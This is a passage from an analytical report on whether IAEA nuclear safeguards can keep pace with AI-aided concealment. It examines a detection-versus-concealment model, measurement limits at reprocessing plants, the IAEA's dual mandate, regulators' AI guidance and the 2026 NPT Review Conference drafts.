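
chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The 0.10 is a minimum, since something may always reveal a programme. (The article first prints the formula with a sign reversed, which would make detection easier as concealment improved, but the later version is correct.) On average, states start one secret programme every 20 years.

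In the "Limited AI" scenario g is 0.23, which corresponds to doubling every three years before the ceiling slows growth down. Concealment catches up when P reaches 55:

120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)) = 55

e^(−0.23t) = (120/55 − 1) / 5 = 0.236

t = 1.442 / 0.23 = 6.27 years

Putting other years into the same formulas gives the whole decade:

| Year | P | D | RAI | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
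| 0 | 20 | 50 | −30 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 34 | 55 | −21 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 46 | 55 | −9 | 97% |
| 6.27 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 55% |
| 8 | 67 | 59 | +8 | 14% |
| 10 | 80 | 59 | +21 | 10% |

Allison and Herzog project that detection will work almost perfectly for five years but will have nearly collapsed by year eight. They estimate an average of 0.17 undetected programmes over the decade, which implies a 16 per cent chance of at least one.

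The "Transformative AI" scenario repeats the exercise with faster growth, assuming doubling every seven months, the pace at which some AI capabilities have grown. In one variation, governments become bolder once concealment is about 40 points ahead of detection, and attempts become up to four times as frequent. In another, the world pays for a detection "moonshot", with larger upgrades of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6.

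| Scenario | Doubling time | Concealment overtakes in year | Chance of an undetected programme in ten years | With bolder governments | With bolder governments and the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 6.3 | 16% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 4.4 | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 1.1 | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The figure of 76 per cent is due more to bolder governments than to AI's effect on hiding. If attempts stay at one every 20 years, the model can't produce more than 0.45 undetected programmes in a decade, because only half a programme starts on average and the model assumes at least a tenth are detected. Transformative AI already gives 0.40. The rest of the increase comes from the fourfold rise in attempts, which Allison and Herzog say they based on plausibility, not precedent.

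They conclude that early spending on detection would pay off well if AI progress is moderate. If progress is very fast, they expect more benefit from controlling the technology, including AI model weights, and from giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

### The assumptions that produce the result

The most important assumption is that faster AI helps only concealment. Without the moonshot, detection gains the same 5 and 4 points whether AI doubles every three years or every seven months. If detection instead started at 50 and followed the same kind of S-curve as concealment, with the same growth rate and ceiling, it would stay ahead at every date in every scenario. In the fastest scenario, its lead would shrink to about one point by year 5 and the chance of detection would fall to about 65 per cent, so fast progress would still be dangerous. This alternative probably favours inspectors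 too much, but it shows that the results depend heavily on the assumed difference in growth.

The model caps concealment at 120 but detection at 59, or 82 with the moonshot, so concealment eventually overtakes detection in every scenario. Allison and Herzog write that the moonshot keeps detection ahead for the whole decade in the Limited AI scenario, and they treat the crossover as infinitely far away. Their formula puts it in year 10.3, about four months after the simulation stops, so the near-zero risk in that scenario depends partly on when they ended it.

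Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile with their stated basis:

- Allison and Herzog set the slope of the detection curve to match an IAEA target of roughly 90 per cent, but at the starting values the formula gives more than 99.99 per cent.
- They check the rate of attempts against four secret programmes discovered since 1991, a count that necessarily leaves out any that nobody found.
- They match the growth of concealment in Limited AI partly to the spread of commercial satellite imagery, which is a detection tool.
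- They write that raising the detection floor from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their formula it would cut the risk by about 6 per cent.

The last of these affects their advice, because they recommend raising the floor as one of the best investments.

Limited AI is also based on an outdated assumption, that AI models would level off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. The best models have since passed that level in mathematics and physics. But its growth rate could still be about right for concealment, which needs machines and material as well as software.

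### Crises and routine improvement

Allison and Herzog treat detection as improving in jumps because, in their account, each past advance followed a crisis. Iraq's secret nuclear program led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Khan network led analysts to combine trade, shipping and procurement data.

Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues (2019), in *IAEA Safeguards*, describe the reforms that ended with the Additional Protocol in 1997 as the last major evolution of the safeguards system. They describe the work since then as mostly gradual, such as combining the available measures for each state. Giving inspectors new legal powers requires the consent of governments, which is presumably easier to get after a scandal.

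Inspectors' tools have a different history. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) traces how the IAEA learned to inspect reprocessing plants, and much of the progress came from planned work. At Tokai, in Japan, an American-led programme produced better volume measurements and new accounting methods. Japan's plan to build a much larger plant at Rokkasho prompted more than 50 experts from five countries and two international bodies to meet between 1988 and 1992 to work out how to inspect it. The IAEA also revised its method of planning inspections between 2019 and 2024, though no scandal had forced it to.

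Detection tools therefore seem to improve more steadily than the model assumes, though perhaps not quickly.

### How long a new tool takes

Near-real-time accountancy, in which a plant draws up its material balance much more often than once a year, is a discouraging example. Researchers studied it at Tokai from 1978, and the IAEA began using it in 1991. Even then, inspectors found the software hard to use, according to Ehinger and Johnson, and the operator lacked reliable figures for its measurement errors.

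Software for existing cameras has moved faster. The IAEA's neural network for spotting fuel casks went from a published trial in 2021 to authorised use at seven Canadian facilities by mid-2025. Two tools are too few to show a trend, but it is reasonable to expect image-analysis software to take less time than new measurements inside a radioactive plant.

Allison and Herzog blame such delays on worries about sovereignty, commercial secrets, validation and bureaucracy. Sometimes inspectors don't need the tool. *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors, reports interviews about monitoring reactors. The interviewees thought it was already enough to count fuel assemblies and back up the counts with seals and cameras. None of them saw a benefit in continuously measuring a reactor's power or fuel use, given the cost.

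Four years would be fast enough for Limited AI, where concealment takes more than six years to catch up with detection, but much too slow for Transformative AI, where concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months.

The IAEA can also respond without a new tool by changing where its inspectors focus. Its acquisition path analysis sorts each state's possible routes to weapons material by estimated time: up to two years, two to five years, or longer. The IAEA checks shorter routes more often and more intensively. To keep the estimates consistent, experts from member states helped define a model secret plant, with standard processing times and a list of the equipment and knowledge a state would need. If AI supplied some of that knowledge, a route could move to another category. The IAEA's procedure already calls for reassessing states' technical abilities periodically, but someone would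 have to notice that AI had changed them, and the IAEA's 2025 account of the method does not mention AI as a factor.

### Physical traces and access

AI cannot stop enrichment plants from giving off heat or reprocessing plants from leaving chemical traces. But it might help a government choose a less conspicuous site or disguise a plant's emissions. AI also helps those searching for hidden plants. Allison and Herzog report early promise in using it on thermal satellite images, although deliberate disguise still makes automatic detection difficult.

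The model includes physical limits only through the ceiling and the floor. It also combines two rather different activities in one index: hiding the production of material and hiding the later, less visible work on the weapon. Detection could remain strong for production but become very weak for weapon work. Detecting production matters more for a state without a stock of weapons material, because the state can't finish a bomb unless it hides production successfully.

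A state that already has the material is a harder case, and better software may do little about it. In *GOV/2026/40* (2026), a resolution on Iran, the IAEA's Board of Governors noted that inspectors had been unable for nearly a year to verify the country's declared enriched uranium, including a large amount of high enriched uranium. The IAEA knew that the material existed and had the means to measure it, but lacked access. Neither side of the index includes a government's power to keep inspectors out.

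### Missing kilograms at a large plant

Even with full access, measurement has limits. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits a calculation about the Rokkasho plant that Marvin Miller of MIT published in 1990. The plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, but its operator was still postponing completion in December 2022, according to SRS Watch's *Japan's Efforts to Stockpile yet more Weapon-Usable Plutonium Suffers Setback* (2023).

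Miller's figures imply that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. An uncertainty of 1 per cent is then 75 kg, more than nine times the significant quantity of 8 kg. The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput

3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg = 246 kg

The factor 3.29 comes from requiring a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The smallest loss that meets this standard is more than 30 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, losing one significant quantity over a year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

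The IAEA was still using the 1 per cent figure in 2001, which Lyman takes as a sign of little progress. The figure also appears in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022, but according to the glossary, such values date from the 1970s and describe what plants should be able to achieve in normal operation. The unchanged standard is therefore weak evidence about how well the best plants measure today.

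**More frequent accounting** helps because less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. With weekly balances, the throughput would be about 144 kg and the formula would give a detectable loss of 4.7 kg, which is below one significant quantity. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate much of the material while it is still flowing, which adds errors that the formula leaves out. At Rokkasho, the IAEA settled on checks about every ten days.

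Weekly balances are also better at catching a sudden loss than a gradual one. If the errors in 52 weekly balances were independent, they would partly cancel, and the smallest detectable loss for the year would fall to about 34 kg. If the errors all came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would add up, and the figure would remain 246 kg.

**Better analysis** can find some of these shared errors. Analysts studying old records from Tokai found that the difference between what reactors reported sending and what the plant measured depended on reactor type. Machine learning can also help interpret readings from individual instruments. In *Machine Learning technique for isotopic determination of radioisotopes using HPGe γ-ray spectra* (2023), a machine learning model identified the composition of plutonium and uranium with smaller errors than the method it was compared with. The model performed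 better on unfamiliar material when its training data covered more types and thicknesses of shielding, which matters because inspectors often don't know what is between the detector and the material.

Software can also combine several sources of data. Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, simulated an enrichment plant and its customers. Their program learns the pattern of normal observations, compares each new set with it, and raises an alarm when the difference becomes large enough. The approach is promising for detecting gradual losses, although a simulation is much tidier than a real plant.

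An accident at the British reprocessing plant Thorp suggests how much good analysis could help. A pipe leaked for months, until about 190 kg of plutonium had collected outside the normal process. Lyman recounts that the safeguards staff were the first to see a sign of trouble, but only after eight months, even though the plant had supposedly been using near-real-time accountancy for years. Software that continuously checked the same figures might have detected the problem much sooner.

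At a Japanese fuel plant in the 1990s, by contrast, the obstacle was physical. Plutonium powder had stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the stuck material in place only to within about 15 per cent, or some 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. It eventually had to remove and clean the old equipment and install new units, at a cost of $100 million, to bring the discrepancy below 10 kg. A better algorithm could have improved the estimate but not removed the powder.

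Cameras and seals partly make up for the limits of measurement by monitoring the routes through which plutonium could leave. A shortfall in the accounts is therefore more likely to be stuck powder than theft. Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved at Rokkasho knew that measurements alone could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity. The plant therefore has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, and inspectors can visit at short notice. Inspectors spent a great deal of time reviewing the camera footage, even with improved software.

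### Safeguards in new reactor designs

Much of the trouble at these older plants came from adding safeguards late. At Tokai, the IAEA concluded that fitting an automatic sampling system into the finished plant would be too intrusive and expensive. At Rokkasho, tests before start-up showed that air was collecting around the measuring tubes in a key tank and distorting the readings, so the operator had to cut parts away at great cost.

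The remedy is to plan for inspections while engineers are still designing the plant, which the IAEA calls safeguards by design. The agency is doing this for molten salt reactors, floating reactors, very small modular reactors and pebble bed reactors, among others. Some will be harder to inspect than today's plants. For example, a reactor that dissolves its fuel in molten salt has no fuel assemblies to count, so inspectors would face some of the same measurement problems as at a reprocessing plant.

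Xinhua reported that the closer work with industry Aparo mentioned at the November 2026 symposium was about designing plants in this way. According to Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, the programme also included a training day on new reactors. AI might help here too. The National Academies suggest digital twins, detailed computer models of a plant, as one way to compare designs.

Starting early is not enough. Rokkasho's operator gave the IAEA preliminary designs very early, but its contracts made changes difficult, and the IAEA could not yet say what it needed. If AI shortens reactor design from years to months, inspectors will have less time to work out what they need, so the IAEA would do well to publish its requirements for each type of reactor before companies ask for them.

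### Evidence that could settle the question

The IAEA could publish the dates on which each new tool first worked, passed its tests and entered routine use, along with the number of facilities that use it. This would show whether detection improves in jumps and whether software is shortening the wait for new tools. Plant operators could run the old and new analysis methods on the same records and report how much the uncertainty falls. Neither step would reveal much to a state that wanted to cheat.

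Historians and intelligence agencies could estimate when each known secret programme began and when outsiders first noticed it. Allison and Herzog ask for something similar, because they had to assume that a programme has about an even chance of escaping detection when the two sides are evenly matched. The estimates would be rough because there are so few cases.

The most direct evidence would come from government-controlled exercises. One team would plan an imaginary secret programme on paper, and another would look for it in simulated satellite images, trade records and inspection reports. The organisers would repeat the exercise under four conditions, with AI available to neither team, only the planners, only the searchers, or both, and record how long detection took. If detection took no longer when both teams had AI than when neither did, it would be keeping pace with concealment, at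 least in the exercise. Allison and Herzog recommend that governments regularly test new routes to a weapon and use the results to improve detection. The details would have to stay secret, but governments could publish the average detection time for each condition.

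## How promotion is weighed against safety and non-proliferation

The IAEA holds much of the evidence that could show whether detection is keeping pace with concealment, such as how long its new tools take to reach inspectors. It also promotes nuclear power and the use of AI in it, so some of the risks it might report would come from its own programmes. People have long argued over whether one organisation can do both jobs well.

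### The argument over the dual mandate

Critics argue that an organisation that exists partly to spread nuclear technology has an incentive to support its growth, because more reactors mean more requests for help, more projects for its staff and more reason for governments to fund it. A finding that AI makes an enrichment plant easier to hide would be awkward for a Director General who promotes the partnership between AI and nuclear technology as "Atoms for Algorithms". The incentive can matter even if everyone is honest, because staff may simply spend their time on the questions they are funded to answer.

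The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because of this kind of conflict. The commission had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power, and Congress moved regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could impose a regulator on American companies without their consent, but the IAEA can inspect only where governments have agreed to it.

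Defenders of the dual mandate build on that difference. Most states accepted inspectors as part of a bargain that also promised them nuclear technology, and an agency that offered only inspections might lose their cooperation. The NPT's parties argued over the wording of this bargain at their 2026 review conference in New York. The United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 18 May session, records that Australia, Japan, Britain and others wanted to add "in conformity with all the provisions of the Treaty", which would include the article on safeguards, to the passages on peaceful nuclear technology. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, replied that one of these passages already repeated the treaty's own words, and that the additions gave an impression of "conditionality", which the group completely opposed.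 Brazil and Russia also resisted the additions.

Japan also complained that the conference's president had weakened a sentence from 2000 about safeguards. Earlier drafts had called safeguards "essential for peaceful nuclear commerce and cooperation", according to an unverified online comparison of the texts, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. In the revised draft, they "help to create an environment conducive to nuclear cooperation".

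In the same session, the Netherlands proposed a sentence reaffirming the IAEA's impartiality, its independence, and its central role in both promoting nuclear energy and ensuring compliance with safeguards. Britain and Spain supported the sentence, while Brazil and Iran thought the text already covered the matter. None of these speakers objected to one body having both jobs. If the IAEA became a pure inspectorate, many developing countries would probably see the change as the conditionality they oppose.

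Defenders also point to the IAEA's structure. The Department of Safeguards has its own head and procedures and several layers of internal review, and it reaches findings that members dislike. In 2024 it withheld its most favourable conclusion from more than half of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Board of Governors has also found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. This is decent evidence that promotion does not stop the IAEA from reporting on a particular country's nuclear material.

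Rules tell IAEA inspectors what to check and how often when they evaluate a country, but no similar rule tells them to study AI's effect on proliferation. An interest in promotion could therefore affect which questions the staff take up, even if it didn't affect any of their answers. Having separate departments for promotion and safeguards doesn't solve this, because both have reasons to favor AI. One recommends it to the nuclear industry, and the other needs it to review satellite images and camera footage on a tight budget.

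### The same risks in promotional and safeguards documents

The IAEA's promotional and safeguards publications can be compared on several risks. The promotional publications are the 2022 roadmap and NR-T-1.26, the 2025 guidance for the power industry. The safeguards publication is STR-406, the summary of the January 2025 safeguards workshop.

| Risk | Promotional publications | Safeguards workshop summary |
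|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can fully explain | Black-box models may fail in conditions without data; no clear route to a licence | Acceptable if the model has a good record in rigorous tests |
| Too little data | Build shared databases and artificial plant data | Try artificial data, but check the models on real scenes |
| Manipulation and intrusion | Left to a separate publication in the 2025 guidance | AI agents could let in manipulated data or intruders |
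| Help for a weapons programme | Not among the new ethical themes of 2022 | AI may aid enrichment and reprocessing; no estimate of how much |

The promotional papers openly discuss how AI can fall short of users' expectations, but say much less about the harm a working tool could do in the wrong hands. The safeguards staff raised that danger but did not assign anyone to study it.

The comparison is only moderate evidence of the bias a critic would expect from a promotional body, because engineers who write for other engineers tend to focus on whether a tool works, and the power-industry guidance had a narrow purpose. It is better evidence of a gap, since neither side has taken responsibility for the question of proliferation.

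The Director General's speeches have the same emphasis. Grossi opened the IAEA's 70th General Conference in September 2026 with a speech that covered cancer treatment, inspections, the war in Ukraine and Iran, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). He called training and the transfer of nuclear technology "indispensable" if everybody is to benefit, and praised the "silent work" of the inspectors. He mentioned AI as a source of demand, because its data centres need electricity. He asked member states to keep supporting all of this work.

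UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the same meeting a gloomier message, warning that the forces driving proliferation were accelerating while safeguards eroded, and that a coming "revolution in nuclear power generation" would need careful management. He was not arguing for less promotion, since he also asked governments to contribute reliably to the fund that pays for technical help to developing countries.

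Grossi's best-known condition for using AI is that a human must make the final decision. When an interviewer asked in July 2026 whether he would use AI in office, he said "Of course" and repeated this condition, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026). The condition fits what his inspectors say about safeguards conclusions. It does not address a government that uses AI to plan a secret programme, because a human would make the final decision there too.

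### How three safety regulators weigh AI

National nuclear regulators have a simpler job than the IAEA because they can refuse a licence and are not expected to promote nuclear power. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out how they think about AI. The paper is neither a rule nor official guidance, and an approval by one regulator would not bind the other two. The three had been working together informally on new technologies since March 2022, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*.

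The regulators are not neutral about the technology either. They write that they "encourage beneficial uses of AI", and expect it to keep workers out of dangerous areas and to find patterns in more data than people can read. World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* quotes them as adding safeguards to the list of things that could benefit. But they make the amount of scrutiny depend on how much harm a failure could do and how far the AI acts by itself:

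| | AI advises and people decide | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety or security | Most freedom to use it | Needs upkeep and controlled updates; less time to step in |
| Failure could seriously affect safety or security | People can check the output and must do so thoroughly | People may not have time to check, so the AI must work or another system must contain its failure |

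A program that helps engineers design a safety system belongs in the lower left of the grid, and an algorithm that controls or protects the reactor belongs in the lower right. The regulators stress that the grid is a way of thinking about risk and doesn't measure it.

The upper row can be deceptive. The regulators describe an AI system that studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends skipping some of the work. The turbine is not a safety system. But if it shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor has to shut down too, and each time the plant relies on its protection system:

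failures per year = shutdowns per year × chance that protection fails in a shutdown

Suppose the protection system fails once in 10,000 shutdowns, and the plant has one unexpected shutdown a year. The expected rate is then one failure in 10,000 years. If less maintenance leads to three shutdowns a year, the rate triples, even though the AI did not change the protection system.

For the lower row, the difficulty is that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. The regulators' answer is old-fashioned engineering. They prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean no AI at all, and several independent layers of defence. An ordinary program could, for instance, block any command from the AI that falls outside a safe range. Then:

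chance of an unsafe command getting through = chance the AI gives one × chance the block fails

Since nobody knows how likely the AI is to fail, a cautious engineer has to treat that probability as 1. If the block that keeps the AI within a safe range fails once in 10,000 attempts, the combined probability of failure is still at most 1 in 10,000, provided the AI cannot interfere with the block. A regulator can therefore accept the AI without knowing how reliable it is, but gives it no credit for safety, so the owner has to justify it by its savings or some other benefit. This approach works only if engineers can define the safe range in advance. The regulators accept that in some uses ordinary technology could not prevent the harm, and that justifying AI there would be very hard for now.

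Sometimes the benefit is large enough that a failure would be tolerable. The regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI-driven machine does the work, people receive less radiation, and the chance that the machine will damage the container may be negligible.

The regulators examine human oversight more closely than is usual in the IAEA's speeches. Reactor operators can memorize the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they can't do this with a neural network. Some operators will distrust it and second-guess everything. Others will see it work well for months and stop checking, so they will no longer be a backup. The regulators therefore want designers to decide beforehand how an operator will notice trouble, take over and later hand control back, and to consider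 alarms that sound when the AI's output is uncertain. Inspectors who review camera footage face the same temptation to stop checking, though they have more time than reactor operators.

The regulators raise similar practical concerns about data. A system that recognises fire in an ordinary building may be unreliable in a room full of safety equipment, because the room looks different. Attackers could also tamper with a model's training data. The regulators want plant owners to monitor a model's accuracy, error rates and signs of interference for as long as they use it. They also favour small modules with one function each, so that engineers can find a fault without taking the whole system apart. The safeguards workshop also favoured small models, partly for different reasons.

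### Licensing a model that keeps changing

In a passage quoted by Hansen, a reporter for the technology site MeriTalk, the regulators call the pace of AI development "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow, methodical approach to change. The problem is partly statistical, because a licence rests on evidence about a particular system and a retrained model is a different system.

Suppose an owner wants 95 per cent confidence that a model makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The model would have to pass about 30,000 independent test cases without a single such error:

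test cases needed ≈ 3 / error rate = 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

If each case takes a minute on a plant simulator, the tests take about three weeks, so a developer who updates the model every week would never finish them. Even a perfect score would apply only to conditions like those tested, and a reactor can enter far more states than anyone can test. The regulators therefore doubt that testing alone could ever give much assurance about most AI systems.

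Freezing the model avoids the repeated tests, but a frozen model becomes less accurate as owners replace sensors and equipment ages. The plant slowly stops resembling the data on which the model trained, which engineers call data drift. Retraining can restore the accuracy, but it may introduce new biases or make the model fit its new data too closely. The retrained model also differs from the one that was licensed.

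The regulators don't resolve this, but two of their suggestions help. The owner and regulator could agree beforehand on which changes the owner may make and which it must report. If a conventional system confines the AI to safe outputs, the regulator could focus on that system, which rarely changes, and let the owner update the model inside it. Neither approach would help much with the uses in the lower right of the grid that conventional systems cannot contain.

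None of the main sections of the regulators' paper is about proliferation. This is reasonable for a paper about developing AI for licensed sites, but it limits what the IAEA could borrow from it. A regulator who applied the grid to an AI tool for an enrichment plant would ask what happens if the tool fails, whereas the proliferation concern is that somebody could copy a tool that works.

### AI in the drafts of the 2026 Review Conference

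Only governments can weigh the three aims of the NPT against one another: disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They have been slow to discuss AI at NPT meetings. *The Nuclear Order and Emerging Technologies*, a report from King's College London, counts 27 references to "technology" in the draft final document of the 2022 NPT Review Conference, which was not adopted. Only one of them concerned the impact of emerging technologies.

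By the spring 2025 preparatory meeting, more governments wanted to discuss AI. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, reports that Costa Rica, Indonesia, Brazil, South Korea and the African Group raised emerging technologies, mostly out of concern about the command of existing nuclear weapons. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states, submitted the first paper in the NPT's history devoted to such technologies, which also covered non-proliferation and peaceful uses. China opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it had no agreed definition.

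The conference itself ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026 under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN. He issued his first draft on 6 May, in the second week, whereas in 2022 delegates had waited until the last week for one, as Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, noted. Four revisions followed:

| Draft | Date | Wording on AI and human control |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 May | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies |
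| Rev. 1 | 13 May | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons; names AI in particular |
| Rev. 2 | 17 May | "Full and effective" human control at all times; measures against risks from AI |
| Rev. 3 | 21 May | Discussions on the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies; no mention of human control |
| Final | 22 May | The same general reference to discussions |

The evidence for these rows varies. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last drafts and confirms that the wording on human control disappeared. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) compares Rev. 2 with Rev. 3. The row for Rev. 1 depends on another unverified comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*. Its quotations from the first draft match the UN's account where the two overlap.

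Many delegations liked the early wording on human control, and several wanted it to be stronger, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*. In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), an angry opinion piece, former IAEA official Tariq Rauf writes that only Russia opposed the language on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, but this is one observer's account. Rauf places the deletion in the final draft, while Elbahtimy, who quotes the replacement text, places it a day earlier, in Rev. 3. Other nuclear powers may also have welcomed the deletion. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals.

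Review conferences decide by consensus, so one government can be enough to remove a sentence. Where states vote, a resolution can pass despite opposition. The United States and Russia both opposed resolutions on military AI in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, but one of the resolutions still passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

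All of this wording concerned weapons that already exist. The drafts came closest to addressing AI's effect on the spread of nuclear weapons in a sentence on safeguards. According to the unverified comparison, paragraph 16 of the first draft called for a regular review of the IAEA's safeguards that would take account of "technological developments". It did not mention AI, but it would have invited the IAEA to examine how new technology affects inspection, including how it might help a state that cheats. By contrast, the clause in the model safeguards agreement covers only the inspectors' own tools.

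The sentence is missing from the passages that the comparison quotes from Rev. 1, but the compiler marked it "removed/reorganized" and so may not have known whether Viet had deleted or moved it. The accounts of the conference by Elbahtimy, Rauf, and Flatoff and Kimball do not mention any delegation objecting to it. Viet was cutting the text from 13 pages to eight and could easily have dropped a harmless sentence that nobody defended.

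### The end without agreement

The conference failed because of a dispute over Iran, not AI. At midnight before the last day, Viet circulated a final draft with one paragraph in brackets, which usually means that delegates have not agreed on it. The paragraph included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the United States insisted on a reference to Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran refused. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that Iran also objected because Viet had dropped earlier language about the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

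On the evening of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no consensus. He chose not to put the draft to the conference, which would have forced any objector to block it in public. He said afterwards that more than one section had caused difficulties. The American delegate said his country had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. Russia's delegate regretted that Viet had not put the draft forward for adoption.

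It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, after those of 2015 and 2022. The treaty and the safeguards agreements under it remain in force. The practical loss for AI was small, because the final draft would have committed governments to little more than discussing risks and benefits. But if Viet had kept the sentence on technology and won agreement, the IAEA's staff could have cited that sentence as a request from nearly all the agency's members.

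### Safeguards as common ground

Alvira, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies in New Delhi, had proposed a way around such disputes the year before. She expected the nuclear-weapon states to resist any detailed talk about military AI, so she suggested that the NPT's parties begin with technical uses of AI in safeguards, such as reviewing camera footage and satellite images. She called this "depoliticising" AI. The IAEA already works on these uses, and every party should want inspections to be more efficient. If governments got used to cooperating on them, they might later manage to cooperate on harder subjects.

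She also recommended an independent group of experts from universities and civil society, who would study the risks and opportunities of emerging technologies and share the results with all countries. Such a group could help fill the gap at the IAEA because it would have no programme of its own to promote.

Alvira raises several objections herself, including that depoliticised AI is an oxymoron because governments and companies develop the technology for political and economic ends. She replies that people can discuss a limited technical subject without first removing the politics. She also concedes that many states without nuclear weapons distrust anything that strengthens non-proliferation while disarmament makes no progress.

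Another objection is that a serious discussion would soon raise questions such as whether AI may contribute to a safeguards conclusion, who is responsible for its mistakes and how the IAEA protects a country's confidential data. Alvira worries that this could "open a can of worms" while the IAEA is still trying out the technology, so she would leave much of the detail to specialists. That is prudent, but it would make any agreement the diplomats reach less valuable.

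Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Alvira quotes, argued in 2024 that "diplomats should hesitate before trying to tackle the AI-nuclear convergence" in official multilateral talks, because doing so might damage what consensus remains on reducing nuclear risks. Like Alvira, she favours narrow technical topics, including using AI to analyse satellite images for verification. They disagree mainly about whether to bring AI into the NPT's formal meetings.

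The 2026 conference offers some support for Alvira. Objections removed the demand for human control but left the mild phrase about "risks and benefits" in place. But the dispute over Iran was about safeguards, and so, in part, was the 18 May argument over conditionality. Using AI to count fuel casks may be a technical subject, but what inspectors do with the count is political. A government that expects an unwelcome finding has no reason to want faster inspections, and it has a veto in NPT meetings.

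Technical cooperation also continues without a consensus of the NPT's 191 states. Australia has supplied software for the IAEA's pond robot, and European Commission researchers have developed video review tools with IAEA staff. These projects don't provide a common view of the risks, so the expert group seems the most useful part of Alvira's proposal. A few governments or a UN research institute could set it up without waiting for the next preparatory meeting in 2028 or the next review conference in 2031.

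## How the assessments are made and what each method can show

If governments set up an expert group like the one Alvira proposed, its members would first have to choose a method. They could hold a meeting of specialists, review an imaginary application, summarise published research or run an experiment. International bodies and AI companies have tried all four. A meeting is a good way to find out what specialists want and worry about. Only an experiment can measure how much AI speeds up a task, but hardly anyone can legally run one on the most sensitive nuclear tasks.

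### Meetings of specialists

The IAEA's 2021 technical meeting began from the view that AI was worth promoting. In the announcement, the IAEA said the meeting's aim was cooperation on AI tools with "the potential to advance nuclear technology and applications". It invited both junior and senior scientists, and left working groups to produce most of the results.

The five-day meeting was a sensible way to collect practical knowledge. People who build software for fusion machines know which data they lack and which methods have failed, and much of this never appears in journals. But scientists who think AI adds little to their field had less reason to attend, and the announcement did not mention export-control officials or anyone else whose job is to think about misuse. The resulting roadmap is therefore good evidence of what specialists in ten fields wanted, but weak evidence of how much AI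 will speed up those fields.

STR-406 is based on a January 2025 workshop on foresight, the practice of looking for developments that an organisation should prepare for. The workshop was the third in the Department of Safeguards' series on emerging technologies. Over three days, 30 experts from universities, research institutes, governments and companies briefed IAEA staff. Five governments paid for some of the experts to attend. The department then edited the discussions into a list of trends and ideas for action.

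The IAEA summary does not record who held each view, how many experts agreed, or how likely anyone thought a development was. Its statement that AI "may be used in nuclear material production" could reflect one expert's passing remark or the firm opinion of all 30, and it would be true whether the chance was 2 per cent or 90 per cent. The summary is adequate as a list of developments to watch, but a manager could not use it to decide how much to spend on each.

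The IAEA could improve on this cheaply by asking each participant for the probability of a dated, checkable event, and scoring the answers later:

score = (probability − outcome)²

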